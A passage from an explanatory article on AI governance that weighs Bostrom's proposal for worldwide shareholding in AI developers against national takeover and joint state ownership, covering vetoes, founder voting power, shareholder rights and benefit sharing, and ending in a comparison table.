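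The company could go further and give foreign governments power over its computers. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them regularly sent approval. Stopping the project would then require at least six countries to withhold approval. The United States would have to accept foreign control over computers on its own territory.

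Bostrom described the company and its host government as having a kind of "dual veto", in which either could block the development or release of a dangerous model. A nationalised laboratory would need only the government's approval. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government each refused the other in disputes over military use and Fable 5, though Anthropic's refusal did not bind its competitors.

A veto for both the company and the government would help with agreements to stop something but hinder agreements to open something up. Either of them could bring about a pause required by a treaty, but if the treaty required foreign inspectors to enter a data centre, the company could go to court to keep them out.

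Wide ownership could also create new opponents of a limit. Bostrom hoped that a financial stake in an American developer would make rival governments a little less anxious to build their own AI, though he did not expect them to give up. But the same stake would give them a reason to oppose any rule that reduced the developer's profits. Pension funds and foreign governments might then join the company in lobbying against a cap on training.

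### Founders, shareholders and the host state

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects the main objections to Bostrom's proposal and his replies. The writer Wei Dai complained that the proposal would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that the present system does not fine people for increasing this risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them financially for following the incentives they faced. He preferred moral criticism, and accepted higher taxes as long as they did not approach 100%. Taxes would reduce the founders' wealth but not necessarily their power, which at Anthropic does not depend on how much of the company they own.

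Ordinary shareholders may have very little control. If founders held 0.1% of a company's shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and all other shares carried one vote, the founders would have half the votes. Bostrom noted that three large asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in big American companies, and compared them to elected representatives who act for many people. But unlike voters, who can remove their representatives, shareholders may be unable to remove founders with extra votes.

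Foreign shareholders would have one modest legal right. Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public interest. A sovereign wealth fund could easily meet that requirement, though it would still have to win in an American court.

The host state would remain the most powerful government in the arrangement, because it would write the safety rules, collect most of the tax and decide whether to restrict exports. Bostrom conceded that other countries might prefer an Intelsat-style project for tax reasons, but he compared his model with a purely American project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, of about 0.96 for such a project, and estimated one of 0.90 to 0.92 for world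 share ownership. The difference is small and assumes that people would own AI shares in about the same proportions as other shares.

Critics also doubted that the United States could credibly promise to leave a successful developer alone. According to Algon, Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American bonds, which suggests they trust the country's financial commitments. But repaying a bond costs a government only money, while respecting a developer's independence might mean giving up control of a weapon. A promise not to seize a company also would not protect it from measures like those the Pentagon took against Anthropic. Bostrom accepted that his model would not suit people who wanted to pause AI altogether.

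Of the three changes, joint ownership would most help governments check on one another, because their officials could work inside the project and some of the computers would be on their territory. But it would also need the most governments to agree, and outsiders such as China would gain no further access unless they joined.

| Ownership | Consent needed | Verification | Sharing of benefits | Concentration of power |
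|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ownership | None to continue; new rules need legislatures or the companies | Regulators, suppliers and staff can reveal violations, but companies can resist foreign inspectors | Shareholders, customers and the home state through taxes | Several companies, many under their founders' control |
| National takeover | The legislature, with courts likely to decide the price | Leaders can open the laboratories to inspectors or hide them; few independent witnesses | The home state, unless it chooses to share | One government controls the models and the regulator |
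| Joint ownership by states | Every founding government and, in practice, the leading developers | Members can check from inside; outsiders cannot | Members, roughly by investment; others by agreement | Several governments, though one may hold most of the votes |
| Worldwide shareholding | Companies and the host government | Much as now, with more public disclosure and perhaps more sites to inspect | Anyone who can afford shares; the host state collects most of the tax | Company and host government; much greater with a single company |
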